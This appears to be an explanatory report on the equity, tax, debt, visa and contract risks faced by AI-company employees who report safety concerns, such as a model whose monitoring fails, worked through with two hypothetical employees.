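When Anthropic listed, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth a combined $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That comes to about $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early employees hold far more than recent recruits. A's $5 million and B's $2 million would both be modest holdings at such a company.

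Much of this wealth depends on staying at the company. Anthropic's options were worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested. Employees appear to have earned a much smaller share of their RSUs, about a ninth. This estimate is based on accounting costs. If the company had listed in June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of the RSUs' cost then and $23.7 billion in later years.

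Anthropic also grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four fifths of its staff had been there for less than two years. On a four-year timetable they would have earned less than half of their first grant, so a typical employee may be closer to B's position than to A's.

### Whether equity keeps employees quiet

*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, compared the stock options that US companies accused of financial misreporting gave to ordinary employees with those granted at other companies. The misreporting companies granted more options while they were misreporting. Among them, those that granted more were also more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

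They favoured the explanation that managers used options to discourage reporting. An option is worth money only if the share price stays above the fixed price at which the employee can buy shares, and news of a fraud can push the share price below that level. An employee who exposes the fraud can therefore lose money even if nobody retaliates.

But the study doesn't prove that options kept anyone silent. A company that inflates its profits may appear to be growing fast, and fast-growing companies often pay in options anyway. The companies that avoided allegations may have committed frauds that were harder to notice. Financial fraud also affects the share price more directly than a safety problem would. Investors might hardly react to news that an internal model is poorly monitored, or might even be impressed by its capabilities. And AI developers give equity to nearly everyone as a normal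 part of pay, so a large grant doesn't suggest that managers are hiding something.

But the basic incentive does apply to A. If A's report made the company's shares fall by 10%, A would lose $200,000 on vested shares and $300,000 on unvested ones, even if the company did not retaliate. Colleagues would lose money too. At Anthropic, a 1% fall costs the average employee more than $400,000, based on the reported figures. People who have done nothing wrong may then resent the colleague who spoke up, and some will find reasons to think the danger was exaggerated.

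Equity arguably makes people freer to speak if they have already sold some of it. Someone with $5 million in index funds can still pay for a house after losing a job. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably vested their stock. Anthropic's tender offer in April paid sellers $4.66 billion, and some of them could now afford years of unemployment.

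I'd expect both effects, but on different parts of the same person's pay.

Cash savings help an employee withstand a dismissal, but being dismissed still costs them their unvested shares. A company can keep that potential loss large by granting new shares, however many the employee has already sold. Coxon had savings in OpenAI equity and little vested equity at stake in his new job, so he was in about the easiest financial position to leave. A is in the opposite position, with $5 million on paper and $150,000 in cash.

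An employee of a private company could improve their position by selling vested shares in a tender offer before any dispute begins. At a listed company, an employee who knows about a serious hidden danger and sells shortly before reporting it might face an accusation of insider trading, if the danger would matter to investors. A trading plan set up before the employee learned of the problem gives some protection. Anyone who already knows should ask a lawyer before selling.

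### What A and B would lose

The table below assumes that both employees hold shares or RSUs, that unvested equity lapses on dismissal, and that the company leaves vested equity alone. In the last two rows, the share price has halved before the dismissal.

| Situation | A loses | A can sell | B loses | B can sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, allowed into the next sale | $3 million | $2 million | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
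| Dismissed, excluded from sales | $3 million | Nothing | $1.6 million | Nothing |
| Price halves, allowed into the next sale | $1.5 million | $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Price halves, excluded from sales | $1.5 million | Nothing | $800,000 | Nothing |

Exclusion costs A money if the price falls before A can sell. It doesn't change A's loss on the day of the dismissal, because A still owns the vested shares. Suppose colleagues sell at today's price, the company keeps A out, and the price then halves. A's vested shares fall from $2 million to $1 million, so exclusion has cost A $1 million. B would lose $200,000 in the same situation. If the company never lists and never lets them sell, A could in effect lose the whole $5 million and B the whole $2 million.

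Once A has been dismissed, the expected cost of being excluded from share sales is $90,000, using placeholder chances of 30% that A is excluded and 30% that the share price halves during the exclusion. That is small compared with the value of the unvested shares. If the company lists within a year, exclusion mostly just delays A's sale, and A might even gain from it, as people who missed Anthropic's April sale did.

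Share prices sometimes fall sharply. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed three trading days later at $81.91, a drop of 27%. A fall in the price reduces what A would lose by being dismissed, because the unvested shares A would forfeit are worth less. A would be poorer whether or not they were dismissed, but would have less reason to stay silent to keep the shares.

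B's position would be much riskier if the equity were options. An option to buy a $100 share for $40 is worth $60, but if the share falls to $50, the option is worth only $10. B's $400,000 of vested equity would then shrink to about $67,000, compared with $200,000 if B held shares. Recent recruits face more of this risk than people who joined early, because the company fixed their option price when its shares were already expensive. B would also have to pay about $267,000 to turn the options into shares, more than four times B's savings, and might reasonably let them lapse.

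## Cash, tax, debt and finding new work after a dismissal

A dismissal would leave Employee A with $2 million of vested equity but only $150,000 in the bank. A can't use the equity to pay the mortgage until A finds a way to sell it, and may have to spend money to keep it. If the vested equity is all options, A has about 90 days to buy the shares, while A has no salary and is starting to pay a lawyer.

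### Buying the shares before the options lapse

Many US startups grant incentive stock options. An employee who uses them to buy shares normally owes no ordinary income tax until they sell the shares, but the purchase can trigger the alternative minimum tax (AMT), a second way of calculating federal income tax. Carta, a company that manages share records, explains that the employee has to calculate both and pay whichever is larger.

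The second calculation adds the paper gain on the shares to the year's other income, subtracts an exemption and applies a rate of 26% or 28% to the rest, according to Qapita's *Alternative minimum tax (AMT)*. For 2026, the IRS sets the exemption for a single person at $90,100 and reduces it once income passes $500,000. The exemption now falls by 50 cents for every dollar above that threshold, according to The Arca Labs' *Alternative Minimum Tax (AMT) 2026*, so it disappears at $680,200.

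Suppose A can buy shares worth $100 each for $40, files taxes as a single person, and loses the job at the end of June after earning $175,000 that year.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of 33,333 shares at $40 | $1.33 million |
| Income for the AMT (salary plus $2 million paper gain) | $2.175 million |
| Tax under the AMT calculation | $604,000 |
| Ordinary tax A owes on the salary anyway | $31,000 |
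| Extra tax because of the purchase | $573,000 |
| Cash needed for shares and extra tax | $1.91 million |

State tax could add more. If A spent the whole $150,000 on shares and the tax on them, A could exercise about 2,850 of the 33,333 options. The rest would lapse, and A would lose $1.83 million of paper gains.

If A could buy the shares for $3 each, shares with the same $2 million gain would cost only about $62,000, but the extra tax would still be about $573,000.

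A can avoid the AMT by selling the shares in the same calendar year, according to VestedGrant's *ISO Exercise Strategy*. The gain then counts as ordinary income, which may mean a larger tax bill, but A would have the money from the sale to pay it. At a private company, this works only if there is a tender offer before the end of the year and the company lets A take part. If A keeps the shares, A may recover some of the AMT as a credit in later years, according to Darrow Wealth Management's *ISO Taxes*. The credit won't reduce the bill due next April, and if the company fails, A will have paid tax on a gain A never received.

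Under the U.S. Code's *Incentive stock options* section, the tax advantage ends three months after the employee leaves, even if the company allows more than 90 days to buy the shares. Someone who buys later generally owes ordinary income tax on the gain straight away. Waiting can still be much better than letting the options lapse. If the company has listed by then and any lock-up has ended, A can buy and sell on the same day and pay the purchase price and tax out of the proceeds.

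### Loans and household bills

A could try to borrow against the shares. Under the U.S. Code, pledging option shares as security for a loan doesn't count as disposing of them, so A wouldn't lose the tax advantage. But few lenders want private shares they can't easily sell, and the company may have to agree to the pledge.

Borrowing against listed shares is easier but risky. Suppose A borrows $1 million against $2 million of shares, and the lender requires the loan to stay below 60% of the shares' value. If the shares fell by 27%, as Anthropic's did in their first days of trading, A would have to repay about $124,000, most of A's savings, at short notice or let the lender sell shares.

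A's $1.2 million mortgage costs about $7,600 a month, assuming a 30-year loan at 6.5%. A bank will usually want proof of income before it lends more against the house, so A would need to arrange a credit line while still employed. If A misses payments, US lenders generally have to wait until A is more than 120 days behind before starting foreclosure. A could also sell the house, which would be painful, but B rents and doesn't have that option.

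Student debt is likely to be a bigger problem for B. Borrowers with US federal loans can often reduce or pause their payments after losing a job, but foreign students mostly can't get federal loans, so they borrow from private lenders or from banks in their home countries. These lenders may be less flexible. If a relative guaranteed the loan, the lender can also pursue the relative for repayment.

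US employees who lose their job can usually stay on the employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they have to pay the full premium, including the employer's former share. This can cost $800 or $900 a month for one person and more than $2,000 for a family. An employer can refuse to continue coverage if it dismissed the employee for "gross misconduct". Companies often accuse employees of mishandling information, so a dismissed employee could also end up disputing whether the employer can refuse coverage. Employees can instead buy a separate policy, normally within 60 days of losing the old one.

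Some employees have also promised part of their equity to charity. If A has only announced an intention to give away half of the vested shares, A can probably postpone the gift. If A has signed a pledge, the charity may be able to enforce it. If A has already transferred the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to charities, A can't take them back to pay for food or a lawyer. Anyone thinking of reporting should probably set aside a year's living costs before making any irrevocable gift.

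### Paying a lawyer

One whistleblower in Kenny and Fotaki's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* recalled a lawyer's terms: "I'm $20,000 to retain and I'm $500 an hour." If the retainer is a deposit against future fees, it pays for 40 hours of the lawyer's time.

Kenny and Fotaki surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, all of whom had left their roles because of what they reported. Of the 40 who gave figures for their legal costs, 17 had spent less than £10,000, 13 had spent between £10,000 and £100,000, and 10 had spent more, including two who spent over £1 million. A $20,000 retainer may therefore cover only part of the legal costs, although 14 of the 48 who answered a question about fee waivers had some or all of their fees waived.

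Under a contingent fee, the lawyer takes a share of any money the client recovers, often a third or more, and nothing if the client loses. The client may still have to pay expenses such as expert witnesses. Suppose A has a 25% chance of recovering $1 million, as in the earlier estimate, and the case takes 200 hours. An hourly lawyer would cost $100,000 win or lose, leaving A $150,000 better off on average. A lawyer who took 40% would leave A with $600,000 after a win, also $150,000 on average. A should choose the contingent fee, because losing with the hourly lawyer would use up two thirds of A's savings.

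But the lawyer may not accept those terms. If A's chance of winning were only 10%, the lawyer could expect $40,000 for 200 hours of work, or $200 an hour, and would probably decline. Employees with weak or unusual cases are therefore the most likely to have to pay by the hour. They could easily include employees who reported a safety danger that no law clearly prohibits. Some groups offer free legal help, and some laws let a court order the employer to pay a winning employee's fees, but the employee can't be sure of either at the start.

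Running out of money can also change how a case ends. Kenny and Fotaki's interviewees said the cost put pressure on them to settle, when they would have preferred to keep fighting to stop the wrongdoing. Some were disappointed that the settlement contained no admission or apology.

### How many months the money lasts

These monthly budgets are invented. A spends $15,000: $7,600 on the mortgage, $1,900 on property tax and home insurance, $900 on health insurance and $4,600 on everything else. B spends $7,000: $3,500 on rent, $700 on student debt, $800 on health insurance and $2,000 on everything else.

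In the second row, A sold $500,000 of vested shares in an earlier tender offer and kept $350,000 after tax. In the last column, the lawyer works ten hours a month at $500 an hour, and the retainer covers the first four months.

| | Cash | No lawyer | $20,000 retainer only | Retainer, then monthly bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | 10 months | 8.7 months | 7.5 months |
| A, after selling some shares | $500,000 | 33 months | 32 months | 25 months |
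| B | $60,000 | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | 5 months |

The retainer takes a third of B's savings but only 13% of A's. Selling a quarter of the vested shares in advance more than triples how long A's cash lasts. If A had put the $350,000 from the sale into the mortgage instead of keeping it in cash, the monthly payment would normally have stayed the same, and A would still run out of cash after ten months.

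Unemployment benefits would make little difference to A. California's maximum has long been $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. That covers less than a month of A's spending, and states can deny benefits to people dismissed for misconduct. Cohen and Schnorr examined borderline misconduct cases in California, in which the outcome depends on which official handles the claim. Approval increased the benefits paid by just over $3,000, or about six days of A's spending.

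### Whether a financial cushion leads to more reports

Unemployment benefits do seem to affect whether ordinary workers report. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls.

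A seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because no benefit increase removes the whole cost of losing a job, but it suggests that fear of dismissal suppresses many valid complaints.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a cut in unemployment benefits instead. In 2013 North Carolina reduced the maximum benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, which halved the total from about $14,000 to $7,000. Dahl and Knepper couldn't count unreported harassment, so they measured the share of complaints that had merit, meaning the employer settled or the federal agency found reasonable cause. If workers become more afraid of losing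 their jobs, they should report only the clearest and most serious cases, and this share should rise. It rose by seven percentage points relative to other states, an increase of more than 30%.

This evidence is indirect, and it depends on the assumption that the cut didn't change how badly employers behaved. People reporting harassment are also usually trying to stop harm to themselves, whereas A is trying to protect strangers. Still, a difference of just $7,000, or two months' pay for someone earning $42,000 a year, may have had this effect. Two months' pay for A is about $58,000, so a fund that paid the living costs of dismissed AI employees might have to be far more generous than unemployment insurance to have a similar influence.

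There is little direct evidence on whether household debt keeps employees silent. The closest research looks at what happens after they report. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos found that whistleblowers were more likely than similar colleagues to face court judgments and liens (legal claims on their property over unpaid debts) in the short term, but the difference later became small. Together with the lack of any rise in bankruptcies, this suggests that some whistleblowers struggle to pay their bills at first but most avoid ruin. The sample contains only people who reported, so it can't show whether people with large mortgages report less often.

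### How hard it is to find another job

AI researchers have good reason to expect new job offers, since few people can do their work. After OpenAI's October dismissals, the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable and worth tens of millions of dollars each. He wrote that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it.

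He was describing the bargaining power of a group of current employees, which is much greater than that of one researcher who has been dismissed. His argument is an opinion about the labour market, without data on dismissed employees. He also thinks the employees' bargaining power may be short-lived, because AI systems could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

The known cases give some reason for optimism about finding new work. Anthropic quickly hired Jan Leike, though he had resigned and was already famous. Among those who lost their jobs after a dispute, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, Timnit Gebru founded a research institute, and Margaret Mitchell joined Hugging Face. All three found good work, but none joined another of the largest developers. Someone less well known might find it harder to raise money for a fund or an institute.

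Kenny and Fotaki's survey is much more discouraging. Of the 77 people who answered a question about blacklisting, 49 said they had seen written proof of it, and only 22 said it had not happened to them. Those who had been out of work were unemployed for an average of three and a half years. Of the 60 who gave details of their income, 40 were earning less than before and 11 were earning more.

These results probably overstate the danger for A. Kenny and Fotaki recruited many participants through support groups, included only people who had left their roles, and surveyed more public employees than private ones. The whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied typically found a new job within about a year, though 16% moved to another state for it. A search of average length would still end two months after A's money ran out and more than three months after B's. A longer search hardly changes A's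 expected loss, but it could force A to sell the house.

AI developers could informally blacklist someone without coordinating, because there are only a handful of leading companies, many of their managers know one another, and a manager can reject an applicant without giving a reason. A company can also damage someone's prospects with a public statement. According to Associated Press, OpenAI announced that the three researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Another developer might then decide not to risk giving them access to its own secrets, even if it suspects the accusation is unfair.

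A skilled researcher like A will probably find work within a year, but not necessarily at a company that offers $3 million in shares. Nonprofits, universities and government institutes also need people who understand AI safety, but most pay far less. A should therefore plan for at least 12 months without a salary. Not counting legal fees, that means raising another $30,000 or cutting monthly spending from $15,000 to $12,500.

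Alexander's argument about scarcity applies much less to recruiters, policy staff and communications managers, because companies can replace them more easily. Dey and colleagues found that ordinary employees bore most of the financial costs of whistleblowing, while middle and senior managers seemed to escape substantial ones. But non-technical staff such as lawyers and accountants can look for work in almost any industry, whereas a specialist in monitoring AI models may have only a few possible employers. The specialist's best-known reference is also the company that dismissed them.

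## What a dismissal means for an employee on a visa

Employee B's savings would last about five months after a dismissal, even with legal fees, but B could normally stay in the United States for no more than 60 days. B couldn't work during that time unless a new employer took over the sponsorship.

Many of B's colleagues are probably in a similar position, although AI developers don't usually publish how many of their staff hold visas. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, only 37% had earned their first degree in the United States, while 38% had earned it in China. These figures are four years old and overstate how many people depend on an employer to stay in the country, because many foreign researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents.

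### The 60 days after the job ends

B's H-1B visa is for specialised workers. Some prominent researchers instead hold an O-1, which is for people of extraordinary ability. Holders of either visa get a grace period when their job ends, whether they resign or are dismissed. It lasts 60 days or until their authorised stay expires, whichever comes first, according to *United States* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may shorten or refuse the grace period. It rarely did so until recently, but Fragomen says refusals are becoming more common, so B can't be sure of the full 60 days.

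B has to find an employer that will file a new H-1B petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). B can generally start work as soon as USCIS receives the petition, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Someone on an O-1 has to wait until USCIS approves the petition.

The company that dismisses B is also legally required to tell the government that the job has ended, so B couldn't treat the notification as retaliation, even if the dismissal was. Miller Mayer's *DHS Considers Elimination of 60-Day Grace Period Following Termination of Sponsored Employment* explains that in some cases the company must offer to pay for B's journey home. The law firm also suggests that employers give advance notice of a dismissal where they can. For B, two months of paid notice could be worth far more than the same money as severance,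 because the 60-day grace period would normally start only when the job ended.

B's chances of finding a new sponsor during the grace period are probably much better than 6%, though official figures don't show how much better. An average of 65,752 people a year on the affected visas lost or changed jobs between 2021 and 2025, and only 3,795 of them, less than 6%, had a new employer file a petition during the grace period, according to Zee News' *H-1B workers could lose 60-day job search window under new US pan*. But the total includes people who changed jobs voluntarily, most of whom presumably had the new employer file before they left. The successful H-1B workers also had a median salary of $131,000 in 2025, well below what AI researchers usually earn.

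### The proposal to end the grace period

In September 2026 DHS proposed to abolish the grace period. Under the proposal, B would be out of status the day after the job ended and would have to leave immediately, unless B had other permission to stay. Jeff Joseph, Manifest Law's immigration strategist, said the rule would need at least a few months to become final (Manifest Law, 2026). Public comments closed on 10 November, and DHS had not issued a final rule when El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* later reported on the proposal. The 60 days remain available until DHS issues one.

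DHS proposes to abolish the grace period, arguing that a work visa should depend on the job that justified it and that checking who qualifies takes up officials' time. Shen (2026), responding for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, points out in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* that DHS created the grace period under the same legal power it now cites for abolishing it. He also expects the change to create more paperwork, because people who lose their jobs would rush to apply for visitor status and their next employers would have to file separate petitions.

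According to El Cronista, DHS estimates that attending a deportation hearing costs each person $204 to $300 in time and travel. DHS accepts that workers may also lose income but, as Shen complains, the proposal largely discusses this loss without putting a figure on it. Neither DHS nor Shen discusses whistleblowers. For them, the main effect of the proposal would be to make a threat of dismissal much more frightening, because an employee on a visa who was dismissed on a Friday would have no right to be in the country on Saturday.

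### Who owes the $100,000 fee

Since September 2025, a presidential proclamation has imposed a $100,000 fee on some new H-1B petitions, and President Trump has extended it to September 2027. The fee applies to workers entering the United States from abroad. An employer doesn't owe it for someone already in the country who needs only an extension or change of status, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*. A new employer that files for a dismissed H-1B worker within the 60-day grace period should therefore be exempt.

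But the exemption doesn't apply if USCIS decides that the worker isn't eligible for the extension, as Mondaq's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* explains. Someone whose grace period has run out may well be ineligible, so filing a week late could add $100,000 to the cost of hiring B. B might still avoid the fee by leaving the US and returning on an unexpired H-1B visa, so B has reason to check the visa's expiry date before making a report.

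For now, courts have blocked the fee. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled against it in June 2026, and a judge in California did the same in September, including for the extended version. The government has appealed both decisions. USCIS has started to approve some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. A small nonprofit that wants to hire B might not be able to afford the risk that the government wins its appeals, though a large AI developer could.

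DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate fee of $103,265 on petitions that count towards the annual limit on H-1B visas. B has already been counted towards that limit, so a new employer's petition for B should be exempt. Mondaq's *Proposed Significant Fee Increase For H-1B Cap Petitions* interprets the proposal that way, but Mondaq's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Additional Fee For H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions* warns that DHS hasn't expressly confirmed this.

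Some companies may also hesitate to sponsor B because of their own past or planned layoffs. A September 2026 executive order directs agencies to consider whether a sponsor has laid off staff in the past year or plans layoffs that would hurt similar US workers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *September 2026 H-1B Changes* (2026).

### Family members and green cards

If B has a spouse and children on dependent visas, they lose their status along with B. National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants* notes that they may also have to leave the country. Some spouses of H-1B workers have work permits that depend on the worker's visa, so the family could lose both incomes. Children born in the United States are citizens and could legally stay, but their parents might still have to leave.

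A green card, which gives permanent residence, ends this dependence on one employer. On the usual route, the employer first shows the Department of Labor that it couldn't find a suitable US worker, then petitions USCIS on the employee's behalf. The employee makes the final application once a place is available under the annual limits. For people born in India, the wait can last more than a decade.

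| Stage when the job ends | What happens to the green card |
|---|---|
| USCIS hasn't approved the employer's petition | A new employer usually has to start again |
| USCIS approved the petition less than 180 days ago | The employee normally keeps their place in the queue, but the old employer can still withdraw the petition |
| USCIS approved it at least 180 days ago | A withdrawal no longer cancels the petition, which can still support H-1B extensions beyond the usual six years |
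| The final application has been pending for less than 180 days | The application will probably fail if the employer withdraws the job offer |
| The final application has been pending for at least 180 days | The employee can generally move to a similar job without starting again |
| The employee has the green card | A dismissal doesn't affect the right to stay |

An approved petition alone doesn't give anyone the right to stay, so in the second and third rows B would still need a new sponsor within 60 days. A pending final application usually lets B stay while USCIS considers it, but this has become less secure. Pabian Law (2026) warns that a pending application may not protect someone from immigration enforcement.

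DHS has also cut the maximum length of applicants' work permits in certain categories from five years to 18 months, and it no longer extends many permits automatically while a renewal is pending. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that this has left some people unable to work legally between permits.

Some researchers can petition for a green card themselves because they have extraordinary ability or their work is in the national interest. A dismissal doesn't cancel that petition. If B has a strong enough record, filing one before reporting would be a sensible precaution, although B might still have to wait years for the green card.

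### What protection a complaint gives

H-1B workers have their own law against retaliation. It forbids an employer to threaten, blacklist or dismiss an employee for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a violation of the programme's labour conditions (J. J. Keller, *What protection do employees have from retaliation?*, 2025). One of those conditions is that the company must pay an H-1B worker at least as much as it pays similar staff, or the local going rate if that is higher. The law would therefore protect B for complaining about being underpaid, but not for reporting that the monitoring of an AI model fails, because that has nothing to do with the labour conditions.

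The protection is weak even for people it covers. The Department of Labor can order an employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, and can bar the employer from the programme for two years, but the penalty is at most $5,000 per violation. Workers who suffer retaliation may be allowed to look for other work in the United States if they are "otherwise eligible to remain and work", according to FindLaw's *What protection do employees have from retaliation?*. That condition is hard to meet once their 60 days have run out.

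Other US laws against retaliation generally protect employees whatever their nationality. They don't stop the 60 days from running, though, and a court may take years to decide whether the dismissal was lawful.

Under the Biden administration, DHS offered workers involved in labour disputes faster decisions on deferred action, a temporary promise not to deport someone, if a labour agency supported the request. B shouldn't rely on this relief, because it was always discretionary and never covered safety warnings as such. DHS's *Clarification of Discretionary Employment Authorization for Certain Aliens* (2026) also proposes to limit work permits for people who have deferred action.

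The 2016 rule that created the grace period also allowed some workers to request a one-year work permit in "compelling circumstances", and DHS gave employer retaliation as an example. But the worker must have an approved green card petition and still be waiting for a green card to become available. After 18 months at the company, B may well not have an approved petition.

### Whether tied visas keep people silent

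There is little direct evidence on whether skilled visa holders report wrongdoing less often, but economists have studied how freely they change jobs. In a 2019 paper based on a national survey of US college graduates, Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found that people on temporary work visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. However, job changes rose sharply when people received their green cards, which suggests that waiting for one had reduced job changes by about 20%.

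Employees on visas can still change jobs, but they do so a fifth less often, which is a noticeable effect for something as ordinary as taking a better job. Reporting a safety concern is riskier, because the employee can't arrange the next job first without delaying the report. The effect on reporting could therefore be larger than 20%, though this is a guess.

Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson found a stronger link to complaints among a different group. When a US programme made deportation more likely, workplaces with many Hispanic employees sent fewer complaints to safety regulators and had more injuries. Most of those workers earned far less than B, and some had no legal status. Still, the result shows that fear of deportation can keep workers from complaining even about dangers to themselves.

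### The United Kingdom and S visas

When an AI developer in the UK dismisses an employee on a Skilled Worker visa, it has to tell the Home Office, which then normally shortens the visa to expire in 60 days. The employee often gets more time in practice, because the 60 days run from the Home Office's decision, which may come weeks after the dismissal. But they have to wait for approval before starting work for a new sponsor. Leading researchers may qualify instead for the Global Talent visa, which doesn't depend on an employer, so losing a job wouldn't affect their right to stay.

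Beri and Baker suggest that the United States give S visas to international AI whistleblowers. These visas currently go to people who give the authorities information about criminal organisations or terrorism, and Congress allows no more than 250 a year. Congress would probably have to change the law before a whistleblower without that kind of information could get one.

Even a broader S visa might not help B much, because a law enforcement agency has to request it and is unlikely to investigate B's claim and finish the paperwork within 60 days. It also wouldn't help someone who reports only to the board. A longer grace period for anyone who files a credible retaliation complaint would be simpler, but DHS is moving in the opposite direction.

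### B's calendar

Suppose the company dismisses B on Monday 4 January 2027, the current rules still apply, and B has no green card application.

| Day | Date | What B needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 January | Get the termination date in writing and call an immigration lawyer |
| 1–30 | Until 3 February | Find an employer willing to act as sponsor |
| 31–45 | Until 18 February | Help the new employer prepare the petition, which needs a Department of Labor certificate that takes about seven working days |
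| 46–59 | Until 4 March | Without an offer, apply for visitor status or arrange to leave |
| 60 | 5 March | Make sure that USCIS has received a petition or application, or leave |

B therefore has about a month to find a job, or six weeks if the new employer's lawyers work quickly. The whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study typically needed about a year.

Applying for visitor status can give B a few more months in the country, though without a salary. But Shen says that USCIS then can't decide a new employer's petition until it has approved the visitor application. If B just stays on, USCIS may refuse later applications, and someone who builds up more than 180 days of unlawful presence and then leaves can't normally return for three years.

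The earlier estimate of B's chance of dismissal after reporting to somebody senior was 10–50%. If B then had a 50% chance of finding a new sponsor in time (another placeholder), the chance of having to leave the country would be 5–25%. Without a grace period, that chance would be close to 10–50%, although a new employer might later bring B back.

Waiting for an immigration step before reporting can reduce this risk, but only some steps make much difference. If USCIS approved the company's green card petition for B four months ago, waiting another two months would stop the company from cancelling it. But the delay would achieve very little, because B would still have to find a new sponsor within 60 days of a dismissal and has used only 18 months of the six years an H-1B normally allows.

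If B's final application had been pending for four months, waiting the same two months would matter far more, because B could then lose the job and look for a similar one without facing the 60-day deadline or restarting the green card process. That is a good reason to wait if the danger isn't urgent, but here the company is already using a model whose monitoring fails. B could give the test results to A straight away and put off any report in B's own name until the two months are over. If B was born in India and faces a ten-year queue, waiting for the green card would amount to not reporting at all.

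## Confidentiality agreements and the risk of being sued

If an employee shows test results to a colleague who can already read them at work, neither breaks a confidentiality agreement. The legal risk begins when one of them takes the information outside the company. The company could then sue that person for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets or both, whether or not it also dismisses them.

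No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an employee for reporting a safety concern. But a lawsuit could ruin B financially even if B won, because each side in the United States usually pays its own lawyer. At $500 an hour, the 200 hours of legal work assumed earlier would cost $100,000, and B would run out of money long before the case ended.

### What an employee may have signed

Most private employers in the United States use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. Employees of AI developers have often signed several contracts that carry different risks.

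Employees normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when they join a company, and it covers anything confidential they learn at work. At an AI developer, that includes test results, model designs and often the existence of an unreleased model. An employee could still argue in public that AI companies monitor their models badly, as long as they used only public information. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology workers, explains that an NDA can't prevent anyone from reporting unlawful activity to the government, but that this doesn't allow them to ignore the agreement in general.

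Some NDAs also require people to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. In GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), Federal Trade Commission officials complained that this gives the company time to prepare its answers. The Commission's competition staff consider terms unenforceable if they impede investigations.

A non-disparagement clause goes further, since it forbids even criticism that is true and already public. Companies often include one in the separation agreements they offer departing employees. In *McLaren Macomb*, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ruled that a hospital had acted unlawfully by offering severance agreements with broad non-disparagement clauses, because the clauses restricted employees' right to discuss working conditions. The ruling is less useful to senior staff, because the law behind it doesn't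 protect supervisors. A later board could also reverse it.

In a separation agreement, the employee usually also gives up any legal claims against the company in return for money. Suppose the company dismisses A and offers three months' pay, or $87,500. On the earlier placeholder figures, A's right to sue is worth about $150,000 after legal fees, so the offer is too low even before A puts a price on keeping quiet. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement signed under duress. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles many US retaliation complaints, won't close a case if the settlement restricts the employee's right to report to the government.

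Invention and data-handling rules are easy to overlook. The company normally owns whatever employees write or build for their jobs, which could include A's notes on why the monitoring fails. Data rules typically ban copying files to a personal device or discussing work on an unapproved app. A company is more likely to dismiss someone for breaking these rules than to sue. Google, for example, dismissed Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential documents. A law that protects a report doesn't necessarily protect copying files to support it, so A should ask a lawyer before saving anything.

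An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Since 2022, a federal law has let employees with sexual harassment claims go to court despite such a clause, but it doesn't help most people who report other problems. In a case described in Mealey's *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (2025), a former Meta employee alleged retaliation for complaining about the company's treatment of women. The judge sent the case to arbitration because it did not involve alleged sexual harassment. A whistleblower at an AI developer who was bound by such a clause would face the same problem unless the whistleblower law they relied on prohibited forced arbitration.

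### Laws that override a contract

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible violation of securities law. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, a company breaks this rule, Rule 21F-17, by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting, according to GAO, and the largest penalty was $18 million.

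The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it covers staff at OpenAI, which is still private. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, reports that the SEC has fined at least one privately held company under the rule.

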